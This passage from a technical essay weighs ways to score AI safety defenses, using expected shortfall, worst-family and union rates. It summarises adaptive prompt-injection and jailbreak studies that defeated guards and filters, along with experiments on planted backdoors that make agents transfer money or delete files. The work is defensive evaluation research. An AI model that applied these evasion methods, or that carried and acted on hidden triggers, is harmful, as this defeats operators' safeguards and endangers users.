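ES_a = max Σ_i q_i × f_i, where each q_i is between 0 and 1/(a × n) and the q_i add up to 1.

We can read q_i as the share of attempts that an attacker devotes to family i. The attacker knows all the success rates and wants as many successes as possible, but cannot use any family more than 1/a times as often as the tests did. The attacker therefore uses the most successful family up to its limit, then the next, until the shares add up to 1. This spreads the attempts evenly over the worst share a of the families, so the attacker's success rate equals the expected shortfall.

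The tail share determines where the score falls between the mean and the worst-family rate. With twenty families and a tail share of 10%, no family can receive more than half of the attempts. Against Defense A, the attacker directs half of them at family 20 and succeeds 45% of the time. With a share of 25%, the limit is a fifth of the attempts and the success rate is 18%. At 100%, the attacker has to follow the tested proportions exactly, so the score is the mean. As the share shrinks toward zero, the attacker can direct every attempt at the worst family, and the score becomes that family's success rate.

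Other coherent measures have the same structure. He et al. cite a general result that, under mild conditions, a coherent measure equals the highest expected loss over some set of probability distributions. Rockafellar calls this "customized" worst-case analysis, in which the user chooses which distributions to guard against and then assumes the worst of them.

This reading suggests a way to choose the tail share, a, from beliefs about attackers. Suppose again that a share q of the attempts against Defense A comes from people who know that family 20 survived, while everyone else picks a family at random. Family 20 then receives q + (1 − q)/20 of the attempts, which is 1 + 19q times its share of the tests. The expected shortfall equals the actual success rate when a = 1/(1 + 19q). If one attempt in 21 is informed, a is about 52% and the expected shortfall is 8.6%. If half are informed, a is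 9.5% and the expected shortfall is 47%. Few testers could estimate q precisely, but even a rough guess reflects the threat better than a conventional tail share like 5%.

### Average and tail scores for eleven models

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used expected shortfall to compare eleven language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on the same 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. The results show how far average and tail scores differ on real models. They are not direct evidence about hidden triggers, because the prompts test for ordinary failures such as stereotyping.

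Three other language models acted as judges, or nearly so: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models under test. The judges rated every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability. After combining their ratings into a harm score h_i between 0 and 1 for each of the four, Abhishek and colleagues computed a total for each answer,

L = −Σ_i log(1 − h_i),

which rises slowly for mild harms and steeply for severe ones. They then took the mean of L over all prompts and the expected shortfall over the worst 5%, or about 45 prompts per model. The table gives seven of the models. Its last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the model's total score that comes from its worst 5% of prompts.

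| Model | Mean | Expected shortfall (worst 5%) | Share of total from the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues rank eleven models in almost the same order by mean and by expected shortfall, although they argue that averages hide large differences in the tail. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, in second and third place, swap positions. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap could be noise. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat are seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper says their order depends on the measure, and the confidence interval for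 the difference between their tail scores includes zero. In relative terms, the models differ more in their means, where the highest is about 14 times the lowest, than in expected shortfall, where the highest is five times the lowest.

The tail scores show more clearly where each model's failures lie. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total comes from about 45 prompts, so its developers could remove much of the remaining harm by studying those. Llama 3.1 405B's failures are spread across more prompts. If safer models generally have more concentrated failures, an average will describe a model less accurately as its developers make it safer.

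Expected shortfall averages the sizes of losses, so the distances between scores must be meaningful. Abhishek and colleagues say that their scores are meaningful only as an ordering. When they averaged the worst 5% on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of the logarithmic scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 swapped places in the ranking. Changing the scale therefore altered the tail ranking as much as replacing the mean with the tail score had altered the original ranking.

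They recommend using the measure mainly as a threshold, which is easier to defend. A buyer sets a limit on expected shortfall, excludes every model above it, and treats models as equal if the data cannot separate them. The 901 prompts separated 44 of the 55 pairs of models.

### The choice of tail share

The choice of tail share can sometimes change which defense ranks better. Suppose Defense C reduces attack success to zero in sixteen of the twenty families and leaves it at 30% in the other four. Its average is 6%, slightly worse than Defense A's. At a tail share of 10%, Defense C is ahead, with 30% against Defense A's 45%. At 15% both score 30%, and at 25% Defense A is ahead, with 18% against 24%. A developer who knew these results in advance could choose the share that favored its product.

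The simplest remedy is to publish the scores for several shares, as in the table for Defenses A and B. Acerbi and Tasche showed that expected shortfall changes continuously with the share and never falls as the share shrinks, so a few points approximate the whole curve well. Value at risk can jump as the share changes. In SHARP, switching from the worst 5% of prompts to the worst 10% or 2.5% reversed the order of only one pair of models each time.

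When a rule needs a single number, someone has to set it by convention. International bank regulators, for example, use the worst 2.5% of losses under the Basel III accord. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, doubt that any one level would suit all uses of language models. An operator giving medical advice may want to focus on very rare failures, but the same caution would make a creative writing model needlessly dull.

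Ordinary safety training often limits the expected harmfulness of answers, which allows many safe answers to offset a few very harmful ones. Liu and colleagues instead train one model to improve its average score on the tail, the worst share of its possible answers to each prompt. The model takes that share as an input, so the operator can set it for each use. In their experiments, it came close to models trained separately for each share. But this tail consists of different answers to the same prompt, so if training never includes a prompt that contains the trigger, improving the worst answers to other prompts may leave the hidden behavior untouched.

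The average is still worth reporting, because ordinary failures also do harm and a low tail score cannot replace a low mean. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, found that training with conditional value at risk makes a system's predicted probabilities more reliable for tail events but less reliable for ordinary ones.

### Estimation error

The worst 1% of 500 tests is five results, so a single unusual one can change their average a lot while barely moving the average of all 500.

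For pooled yes-or-no results, expected shortfall below its ceiling is the success rate divided by a constant, so it has the same relative error as the success rate despite the smaller sample. But if the tester uses noisy measurements to decide which families belong in the tail, the estimate is biased upward, though less than the worst-family rate is. Under Defense B, with 50 attempts per family, the five highest measured rates would average about 8.2%, compared with 10.6% for the single highest. A tester can avoid this bias by using half of the attempts to pick the worst families and the other half to measure them, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step.

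Losses in dollars can be much harder to estimate than success rates, because they have no upper limit. In *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk*, Bartl and Eckstein (2026) simulated heavy-tailed losses, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. They drew a million samples of 3,250 losses each and estimated the average of the worst 10%. The usual estimate sometimes missed the true value by more than 1,000%.

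Their alternative divides the data into blocks, estimates expected shortfall in each, and finds a range near the middle of the block estimates. If the estimate from the full data falls outside this range, the method moves it to the nearest edge. In the same simulations, the new estimate was never wrong by more than 45%. It can also tolerate a small share of deliberately falsified data.

When testing for hidden behaviors, however, the extreme value may be what testers are looking for. Suppose that 3,249 tests cause little or no loss and one sets off a hidden behavior that destroys a database. The block method would treat that result as an outlier and largely remove its influence. The method is sensible for estimating the typical loss from frequent incidents, but testers should investigate an extreme failure before using any method that discounts it.

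### The dispute over the axioms

Some specialists in financial risk reject the case for expected shortfall altogether. For example, He et al. argue that subadditivity is a poor requirement because combining two businesses can create new risk. They suggest that if Barings Bank had put its Singapore unit in a separate institution, the unit's collapse in 1995 would not have brought down the whole bank.

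AI systems have a similar problem. A model that can run commands and a model that holds passwords may each be fairly harmless until someone connects them, much like the notes in Gao and colleagues' split attacks. But subadditivity concerns the sum of two given losses, L₁ + L₂, and it does not apply here because connecting the systems changes the losses. Separate tests therefore cannot put a limit on the risk of a combined system, whatever measure the tester uses.

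He and colleagues also point out that value at risk breaks subadditivity less often than its critics imply. Some well-known counterexamples work at the 5% level but fail at 1%. The example of the two 4% failures also fails at 1%, because each scores 1 and the pair also scores 1, which satisfies the axiom. But the studies they cite in its defense mostly concern asset returns, which vary smoothly. A hidden behavior either occurs or doesn't, and its value at risk is zero whenever its probability is below the chosen level.

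Their other main objection is that expected shortfall is not elicitable. A measure is elicitable if there is a scoring rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting its true value. Squared error works for the mean and absolute error for the median, but no rule works for expected shortfall alone. Some rules score expected shortfall and value at risk together, but He and colleagues show how one of them can mislead. In their example, a bank that understates its expected shortfall by as much as 45% can score better than a rival that reports it correctly but understates value at risk by the same proportion.

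This objection matters to a regulator who compares banks' daily forecasts with their actual losses, but it matters less to someone testing a defense, who calculates the score directly from the results and can let another team repeat the tests. It would apply to AI companies too if they had to forecast their losses from incidents.

As a replacement, He and colleagues recommend median shortfall, the median loss within the tail. It is elicitable, and a single corrupted data point cannot move it far, whereas one can shift expected shortfall by any amount. But median shortfall ranks the two defenses in the wrong order. At a tail share of 25%, Defense A's five worst families have success rates of 90%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so its median shortfall is 0%, while Defense B's is 4.5%. The median ignores the one family that survived Defense A because it is insensitive to a single extreme value, whether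 that value is an error or a real result.

### Triggers outside the test set

Expected shortfall can add weight only to triggers in the test set. In its dual form, the attacker may use each trigger family up to 1/a times as often as the tests did, so a family the tests never used still has zero weight. The mean and the maximum also leave out untested triggers.

Suppose there are thousands of families, 5% of which survive a defense, and a tester picks twenty families at random. The chance that the test includes no survivors is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In that case, every success rate in the test would be zero, and so would the expected shortfall at every tail share.

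A cautious tester can reserve part of the tail for the unknown. Suppose that 1% of future use will involve untested triggers, and that in the worst case all of them work. For Defense B at the 5% level, the tail then contains 1% of use with a success rate of 100% and 4% with a success rate of 4.5%. The score rises from 4.5% to

(0.01 × 100% + 0.04 × 4.5%) / 0.05 = 23.6%.

Most of that figure comes from the assumption about untested triggers. If the tester had assumed 5% instead of 1%, the score would be 100% for every defense. Extreme value theory, which uses the largest observed values to estimate how often still larger ones will occur, may help with rarer failures of a kind already in the tests, but it doesn't help with a trigger unlike any the tester has tried.

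## The case for reporting the worst attack family

Attackers use the attack family that works, and if they don't know which one that is, they try several and keep the best. Security researchers therefore score a defense by the strongest attack against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defense is not robust if even one attack adapted to it succeeds.

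The simplest score of this kind is the worst-family rate, with expected shortfall as the middle ground between it and the mean.

The worst-family rate removes the need to guess how attackers will divide their efforts. If they devote a share w_j of their attempts to family j, which has a success rate of f_j, then

Σ_j w_j × f_j ≤ max_j f_j

for any set of shares. A worst-family rate of 4.5% means that no mix of the tested families succeeds more than 4.5% of the time per attempt.

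The case for reporting the worst attack family is strongest for planted backdoors, because the attacker already knows the trigger. It is weaker for triggers that users set off by accident, because nobody is choosing the attack family.

### Worst-family rate and union score

Researchers use "worst case" for two different scores. The worst-family rate first averages over requests and then takes the highest family. The union score counts a request as broken if any family breaks it, and then averages over requests. Let b_ij = 1 if family j breaks request i and 0 if it doesn't. For n requests,

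worst-family rate = max_j (Σ_i b_ij / n),

union score = Σ_i (max_j b_ij) / n.

Suppose a tester tries three families on five requests.

| Request | Fixed phrases | Change of language | Multi-turn persuasion | Any family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | – | broken |
| 2 | broken | – | – | broken |
| 3 | – | broken | – | broken |
| 4 | – | – | broken | broken |
| 5 | – | – | – | – |
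| Success rate | 40% | 40% | 20% | 80% |

The mean rate across the three families is 33%, the worst-family rate is 40%, and the union score is 80%. The union score is twice the worst-family rate because the families mostly break different requests. If they had all broken only requests 1 and 2, the union score would be 40%.

The worst-family rate is a suitable measure when an attacker must choose one method in advance, such as someone whose trigger is already in the model. If the attacker can try every family on each request and needs only one to work, the union score is suitable.

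The choice affects the gap between Defenses A and B. With one try from each of the twenty families, the union score for Defense A is 90%, since only family 20 works against it. For Defense B, it is 1 − 0.955²⁰, or about 60%, if the tries are independent. Defense B is still better, but its lead falls from 85.5 percentage points to about 30.

Researchers adopted the union score some years ago for testing whether small changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which counts an image as safe only if all four fail on it. They found that some attacks failed badly against particular classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well. Attacks with similar overall success rates also succeeded on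 different images.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then applied AutoAttack to more than 120 defenses. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it lists each classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best available estimate from any source. If someone finds a stronger attack on a defense, they can correct that estimate without changing the standard test.

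### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Developers have mostly tested language model defenses on fixed collections of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues retested twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular defense. Some of the defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent reads.

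Three of the twelve defenses add reminders or other text to the model's prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate filters that look for attacks. The last two run a hidden check, such as giving a model a secret to repeat and seeing whether suspicious text stops it from doing so.

There were four kinds of attacker:

- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the prompt;
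- reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks;
- a search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising earlier attempts;
- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

For each defense, Nasr and colleagues ran whichever of the four attacks they thought most likely to work. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

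The table gives some of the results from the search on two models and 80 prompt-injection scenarios. "Fixed" is the success rate of a standard attack that does not adapt to the defense.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks text in the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
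| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

For GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, even without a defense, so it provided no evidence about any of the defenses. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the fixed attack's success by 100% but the search's success by only 29%. It also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

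The competition shows how far an average can be from a union score. With one defense on GPT-5 Mini, 0.2% to 0.3% of the participants' submissions succeeded, but together the participants defeated every challenge. Nasr and colleagues also compared people with the search on 29 scenarios both had attempted. The search broke 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario, the best single participant broke 75%, and the participants together broke all 29.

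These experiments are less informative about planted triggers. A search improves because near misses score better than complete failures, but a backdoor that needs an exact phrase may give the attacker no such feedback. So although the results show how badly a fixed test can underestimate a determined attacker, the same search might not find a backdoor whose trigger only its author knows.

Later tests have mostly found the same pattern. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) took the highest success rate against each of several defenses on a small open model. These maximums averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a much smaller increase than Nasr and colleagues found. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report another competition, in which 464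 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants breached every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

The exceptions are mainly defenses that work outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defenses. The attacker eventually broke every defense that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defense that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

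Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which applies fixed rules about the actions an agent may take. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically for it did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence, because they used one small model and a single attack template. A plausible reason for the result is that a rule against sending money to new accounts applies however persuasive the injected text is. The same rule would also stop a hidden behavior from making such transfers, whatever its trigger, but it would not stop harmful actions that the rule's author had not thought of.

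### One guard, two attack families

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a clear example of a defense that looks strong until someone tests it against a second attack family. They tested seven safeguards one at a time on Vicuna, an older open model, and attacked each with 100 harmful requests in three runs. One safeguard was a guard model, a second language model trained to recognize harmful prompts and answers.

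The first attack family was a genetic search, which combines stock sentences around the request and keeps the combinations that work best. The second was another language model that read Vicuna's reply and rewrote its own prompt. The median budget per request was 720 candidate prompts for the genetic search and 24 for the language model. The table includes one other safeguard, an aggregator that runs several slightly altered copies of each prompt and takes a vote. The last three columns come from the published counts.

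| Safeguard | Genetic search | Language-model attacker | Mean | Worst family | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 22.3% | 48.2% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| Aggregator | 64.7% | 18.7% | 41.7% | 64.7% | 69.0% |
| Guard model | 3.0% | 19.3% | 11.2% | 19.3% | 21.3% |

A developer who had tested the guard only against the genetic search would have reported that it lowered attack success by 96%. Against the language-model attacker, it lowered success by 13%, from 67 breaches in 300 attempts to 58, a difference that could be chance. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because Alotaibi and Ahmed started their attacks on each safeguard from prompts that had already worked with no safeguard in place.

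The guard did worse against the language model even though that attacker had a thirtieth of the tries, so the difference in budgets cannot explain the result. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute it to the style of the prompts. The guard recognized the stock sentences as a jailbreak, while the language model rewrote the request itself until it looked harmless. With an equal number of tries, the language model might have succeeded even more often.

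Even so, the guard has the best mean, worst-family rate and union score of the safeguards in the table. Reporting the worst-family rate corrects the claim that the guard stops 97% of attacks, but it can still mislead. The rate falls from 74.0% to 19.3%, but those figures come from different attack families, so the drop can look like solid protection even though the guard barely affected one family. Readers need each family's rate with and without the guard to see this.

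Results differed even more between attack families for another safeguard in the study, a filter that looks for improbable text. It blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string and none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that testing safeguards separately underestimated how often attackers could break them in combination. Judging by the requests that broke each of six safeguards individually, attackers should have broken the six together 47% of the time. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the combined system directly, they succeeded 57% of the time.

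### Repeated attempts

Defense B has a far lower worst-family rate than Defense A, but that rate is for a single try, and few attackers have to stop after one. If each try independently has a 4.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 37% after 10 tries, 90% after 50 and 99% after 100. An attacker who makes 50 tries against Defense B is therefore as likely to succeed at least once as an attacker who makes one informed try against Defense A.

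Real success rates often rise more slowly than they would if each attempt were independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in a test of prompt injection against coding agents. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. They were probably lower because some scenarios were much harder to break than others. But a 63% success rate is still worrying, and it would be hard to predict from the single-attempt rate.

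Measuring success over a thousand tries directly is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict it from a hundred tries per request. It has three steps:

- Make n attempts on each request and count the successes.
- Assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Then find the parameters that make the observed counts most likely. The counts follow what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution.
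- Use the fitted curve to calculate how many requests will withstand N attempts.

A request with success probability θ withstands N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaged over the beta distribution, this is approximately a constant times N^(−α) when N is large. Feng and colleagues remove the constant by starting from the measured success rate after n tries, which gives

ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n / N)^α.

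Suppose attackers break 60% of requests within 100 tries. If α is 0.4, the formula predicts they will break 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%, within 1,000 tries. If α is 0.1, it predicts only 68%. A small α means many requests have a success probability very close to zero, so extra tries add little.

Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points (the paper's introduction says 1.25), compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries, so which family is worst depends on how many tries an attacker can make. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one was less successful on a single try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

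The method has limits that matter for hidden behaviors. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the prediction always approaches 100% as tries increase, even if some requests can never succeed. The fit also applies only to one attack, model, judge and set of requests. Testers may learn a lot about ordinary failures from a thousand prompts without the trigger, but still not learn how the model behaves when the trigger appears.

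### Dependence on the attacks tested

One fair objection to the worst-family rate is that it depends on which attacks the tester tried. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared two automated attack methods on a small open model. A gradient method succeeded 24.1% of the time, and a method in which a language model refines its own prompts succeeded 45.2% of the time. A tester who used only the gradient method would have reported a worst-family rate about half as high.

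The attacker's skill and budget also matter. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), the most robust model resisted every attack by three weaker models. Against the strongest attacker, it held in 87% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 queries per scenario, and in 66% when the attacker had its full budget.

The average depends on the choice of attacks too, and a developer can manipulate it more easily than the worst-family rate or the union score. Adding ten useless attacks lowers the average but leaves the other two scores unchanged. No added attack can lower them, so apart from sampling noise and mistakes by the judge, they are lower limits on what an attacker could achieve.

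Comparing two defenses is harder, because a team that puts more effort into attacking its rival's defense than its own will make its own look better. A standard set of attacks would help, as AutoAttack did for image classifiers, but *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) acknowledges that no equivalent exists yet for jailbreaks. Until one does, testers can list the attack families they tried and how many attempts they made with each.

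Strong attacks also exploit weaknesses in the judge. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, it learned in one case to raise its score by repeating the same string many times, which did not show that the defense had failed. For this reason, they checked all their successful attacks by hand. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* reports that automated judges overstated attack success by up to 213% compared with human reviewers. The worst family's successes are therefore the most important ones for a person to check.

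### Scores near 100%

Another objection is that a strong enough attacker will push success rates toward 100% against every defense, leaving nothing to compare. This does happen with Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the search succeeded at least 89% of the time against all but one of the defenses in the table. But buyers still need to know if a defense fails nine times in ten against a capable attacker, even if its competitors are no better.

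Not all defenses fail badly against their worst attack family. The code that checked answers for secrets leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard had a union score of 21.3%. A worst-family score is supposed to identify defenses like these. An average over old attacks would have given many weaker defenses similar scores.

When attack success rates cluster near the top of the scale, testers can compare defenses by how much effort an attacker needs to break each one. Nasr and colleagues counted the queries their search needed before its first success in each scenario. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. For GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 without a defense and 110 with MELON. These medians leave out scenarios that the search never broke, so testers should report them alongside the success rate.

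### The upward bias of a maximum

The upward bias already noted for Defense B is a weakness of the worst-family rate. If twenty families all have a true success rate of 5% and a tester makes 50 attempts with each, the most successful family will typically succeed about six times, giving a worst-family rate of 12%.

More testing reduces the bias in the highest observed rate. If all twenty families have a true rate of 5%, the highest observed rate would usually be around 7% with 500 attempts per family. Splitting the data, as with expected shortfall, avoids the bias. If further tests are too expensive, a calculation can show whether chance could easily explain the highest rate. With the same true rate and 50 attempts per family, the chance that any family succeeds nine or more times is about 1.5%. A family that reaches 18% is therefore probably worse than the others, while one at 12% may be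 higher only by chance.

The bias is serious when families are nearly equal, but it cannot make Defense B look like Defense A, because noise could not plausibly raise a true rate of 4.5% to a measured 90% in 50 attempts. The tester may also have missed the strongest family or used it badly, which would make the reported worst case too low. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel, because the first depends on the number of attempts and the second on the tester's skill and imagination.

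### The cost of a success

A success rate doesn't show how expensive it is to keep trying. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, proposes also reporting the expected cost per success. This is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one example, a model solved a cryptography challenge in 1.7% of runs. At $3.81 per run, each success cost about $224. A harder challenge had a higher success rate, 4.16%, but each run cost $40.18, so each success cost $965.

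The measure was meant for models' abilities, but it also works for defenses. Suppose each attempt against Defenses A and B costs $1. Under Defense B, a success costs an average of $1 / 0.045, or about $22. Under Defense A, an attacker who picks families at random also pays about $22 on average for the first success. After that, the attacker knows which family still works, and each further success costs about $1.11. If the attacker shares this knowledge, others can pay the lower price from the start.

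Cost matters most when attackers can choose among many targets and a failed attempt has few consequences. It matters less when a failure would alert the defenders or close off the method. In Irregular's example, a state-backed group attacking one important system may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts than about a low price. Prices also fall over time, and a skilled attacker may pay less than the tester did.

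The expected cost of an attack can supplement the worst-family rate but cannot replace it. If an attack could cause a catastrophe, raising its cost from $22 to $2,200 will deter few of the people who want to carry it out. Someone who planted a backdoor already has the trigger and may have to pay for only a single prompt.

The formula is undefined when there are no successes, because it would divide by zero, but testers can still report what they spent. As Irregular points out, a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

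## Does a lower attack success rate mean the hidden behavior is gone?

A lower attack success rate sometimes means the hidden behavior is gone. But the rate only measures how often a particular set of triggers produces one unwanted behavior, so it can fall while the model is still unsafe. The trigger may now set off a different action, the model may word the same bad answer differently, or untested triggers may still produce the original behavior. Researchers can tell these cases apart by planting a backdoor themselves, applying a defense, and then using the trigger to check what remains of the behavior.

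### Overwriting one backdoor with another

Huang and colleagues did this with their backdoored agents, which they built on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the agents on simulated office, banking and everyday tasks. Each backdoor paired one trigger, such as a place name or a language, with one of seven harmful actions. The model also learned to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before it acted, so the team could measure separately whether it still recognized the trigger and whether it still carried out the action.

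They then tested a two-step defense like the one by Lin and colleagues. The defender first plants a second backdoor, here with a different trigger and action from the original. The defender then removes it, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

The table shows what had happened to the original backdoor after step one alone.

| Outcome | Response to the original trigger | Cases |
|---|---|---|
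| Erased | Original action below 5%, trigger mostly unrecognized | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original action at 5% or less, trigger still recognized | 19 |
| Partly surviving | Mainly rates between 5% and 50% | 10 |
| Persistent | Original action at 50% or more | 15 |

The paper's summary gives the 56% as a share of 115 experiments, but it is a share of the 100 in which the defender's own backdoor was successfully installed. As a share of all 115, it would be 49%. A flow chart in the same paper covers only the 105 experiments in which the defender retrained all of the model's weights.

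A tester who measured only the original action would have counted 75 of the 100 backdoors as removed, including the 19 that were rerouted. In eight of those 19, the original trigger now set off the defender's planted action at least half the time. Since the defender's backdoors used the same list of harmful actions, a trigger that once made the model delete a file might now make it transfer money. The 56 erased backdoors also include some "covert reroutes", in which the model no longer announced the trigger but still carried out the defender's action. A defender can make rerouting much less dangerous by planting a harmless response, as Lin and colleagues did with "What can I say".

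Only ten of the 100 backdoors were in the middle group. Most either stopped producing their original action or kept producing it at least half the time. This pattern is closer to Defense A than to Defense B in the twenty-family example, and an average over all 100 would describe few individual models.

Step one worked best when the two triggers came from the same family, such as two place names or two languages. In those cases the original backdoor never persisted, although it was often rerouted. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot match its family on purpose. Planting one backdoor from every known family might help, but it could still miss a family the defender hadn't thought of.

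A backdoor's attack success rate before the defense was a poor guide to how well the backdoor would survive. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and planted them again, using training examples written by a different language model. Both versions of each backdoor worked 100% of the time at first. After step one, the original versions still worked 54% to 77% of the time, but four of the five new ones had disappeared. Some of this difference may be chance, because the team picked the five for their persistence, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated.

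### What was left after step two

Step two cleared most of the remaining backdoors. Huang and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they trained the model to ignore the second trigger and carry on with the user's task. The original backdoor's ASR ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. In the other, they trained the model to announce the second trigger, decline the planted action and continue with the task. This brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

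Together that makes 35 out of 40 runs, a good result for a defender who knows nothing about the original backdoor. But the 40 runs included relatively few backdoors that had persisted through step one, so the defender's success rate on the hardest cases may be lower. The banking tests for most triggers also had only 16 tasks, so an ASR "below 5%" means no successful attacks in 16 attempts.

Unlike the researchers, a real defender could test only the second trigger. That backdoor's ASR was at most 2% in all 40 runs, but in five of them the original backdoor still worked at least 5% of the time. Removing the known backdoor is therefore encouraging but imperfect evidence that the unknown one is gone.

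### Several backdoors in one model

An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. Huang and colleagues trained models with two, three or four backdoors, then applied step one. They checked 78 combinations of an original backdoor and a defender's backdoor, and step one erased the original in 28 (about 36%). Most of the additional backdoors that survived were rerouted or partly surviving rather than fully persistent.

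Step two again did much better, bringing the attack success rate of the original backdoors below 5% in 19 of 21 cases when the defender knew none of the original triggers. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the original triggers and trained the model to ignore it, which also cleared 52 of the 60 other backdoors (87%) in the same models.

| Backdoors planted together | Other backdoors cleared, by model |
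|---|---|
| Two | 2 of 2, 1 of 2, 1 of 2 |
| Three | 6 of 6, 6 of 6, 6 of 6 |
| Four | 11 of 12, 11 of 12, 8 of 12 |

The failures were concentrated. Removing the backdoor triggered by a range of network addresses was the least likely to remove the others, and in one model a French-language trigger still caused money transfers 100% of the time afterward. The 87% average therefore doesn't reflect the risk from an attacker who knows the French trigger.

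### Traces inside the model

Huang and colleagues also examined one model's internal activity with the J-lens, a technique that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model toward. Before the defense, when the network address matched, trigger-related words dominated the later layers and the model transferred money. After both steps of the defense, the model gave a normal answer to the same address. Normal words dominated the final layers, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten most strongly promoted in earlier layers.

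These traces do not prove that the backdoor could return. Before the defense, trigger-related words were also prominent for a harmless address, on which the backdoor never acted. A trace may be an inactive remnant, or later training may be able to reconnect it to the action. Finding out which would require retraining the model and testing the trigger again.

### When one removal spreads to other backdoors

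Other experiments support the idea that removing one backdoor can remove others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Most contained eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". The triggers made a model switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, use all capitals or all lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences.

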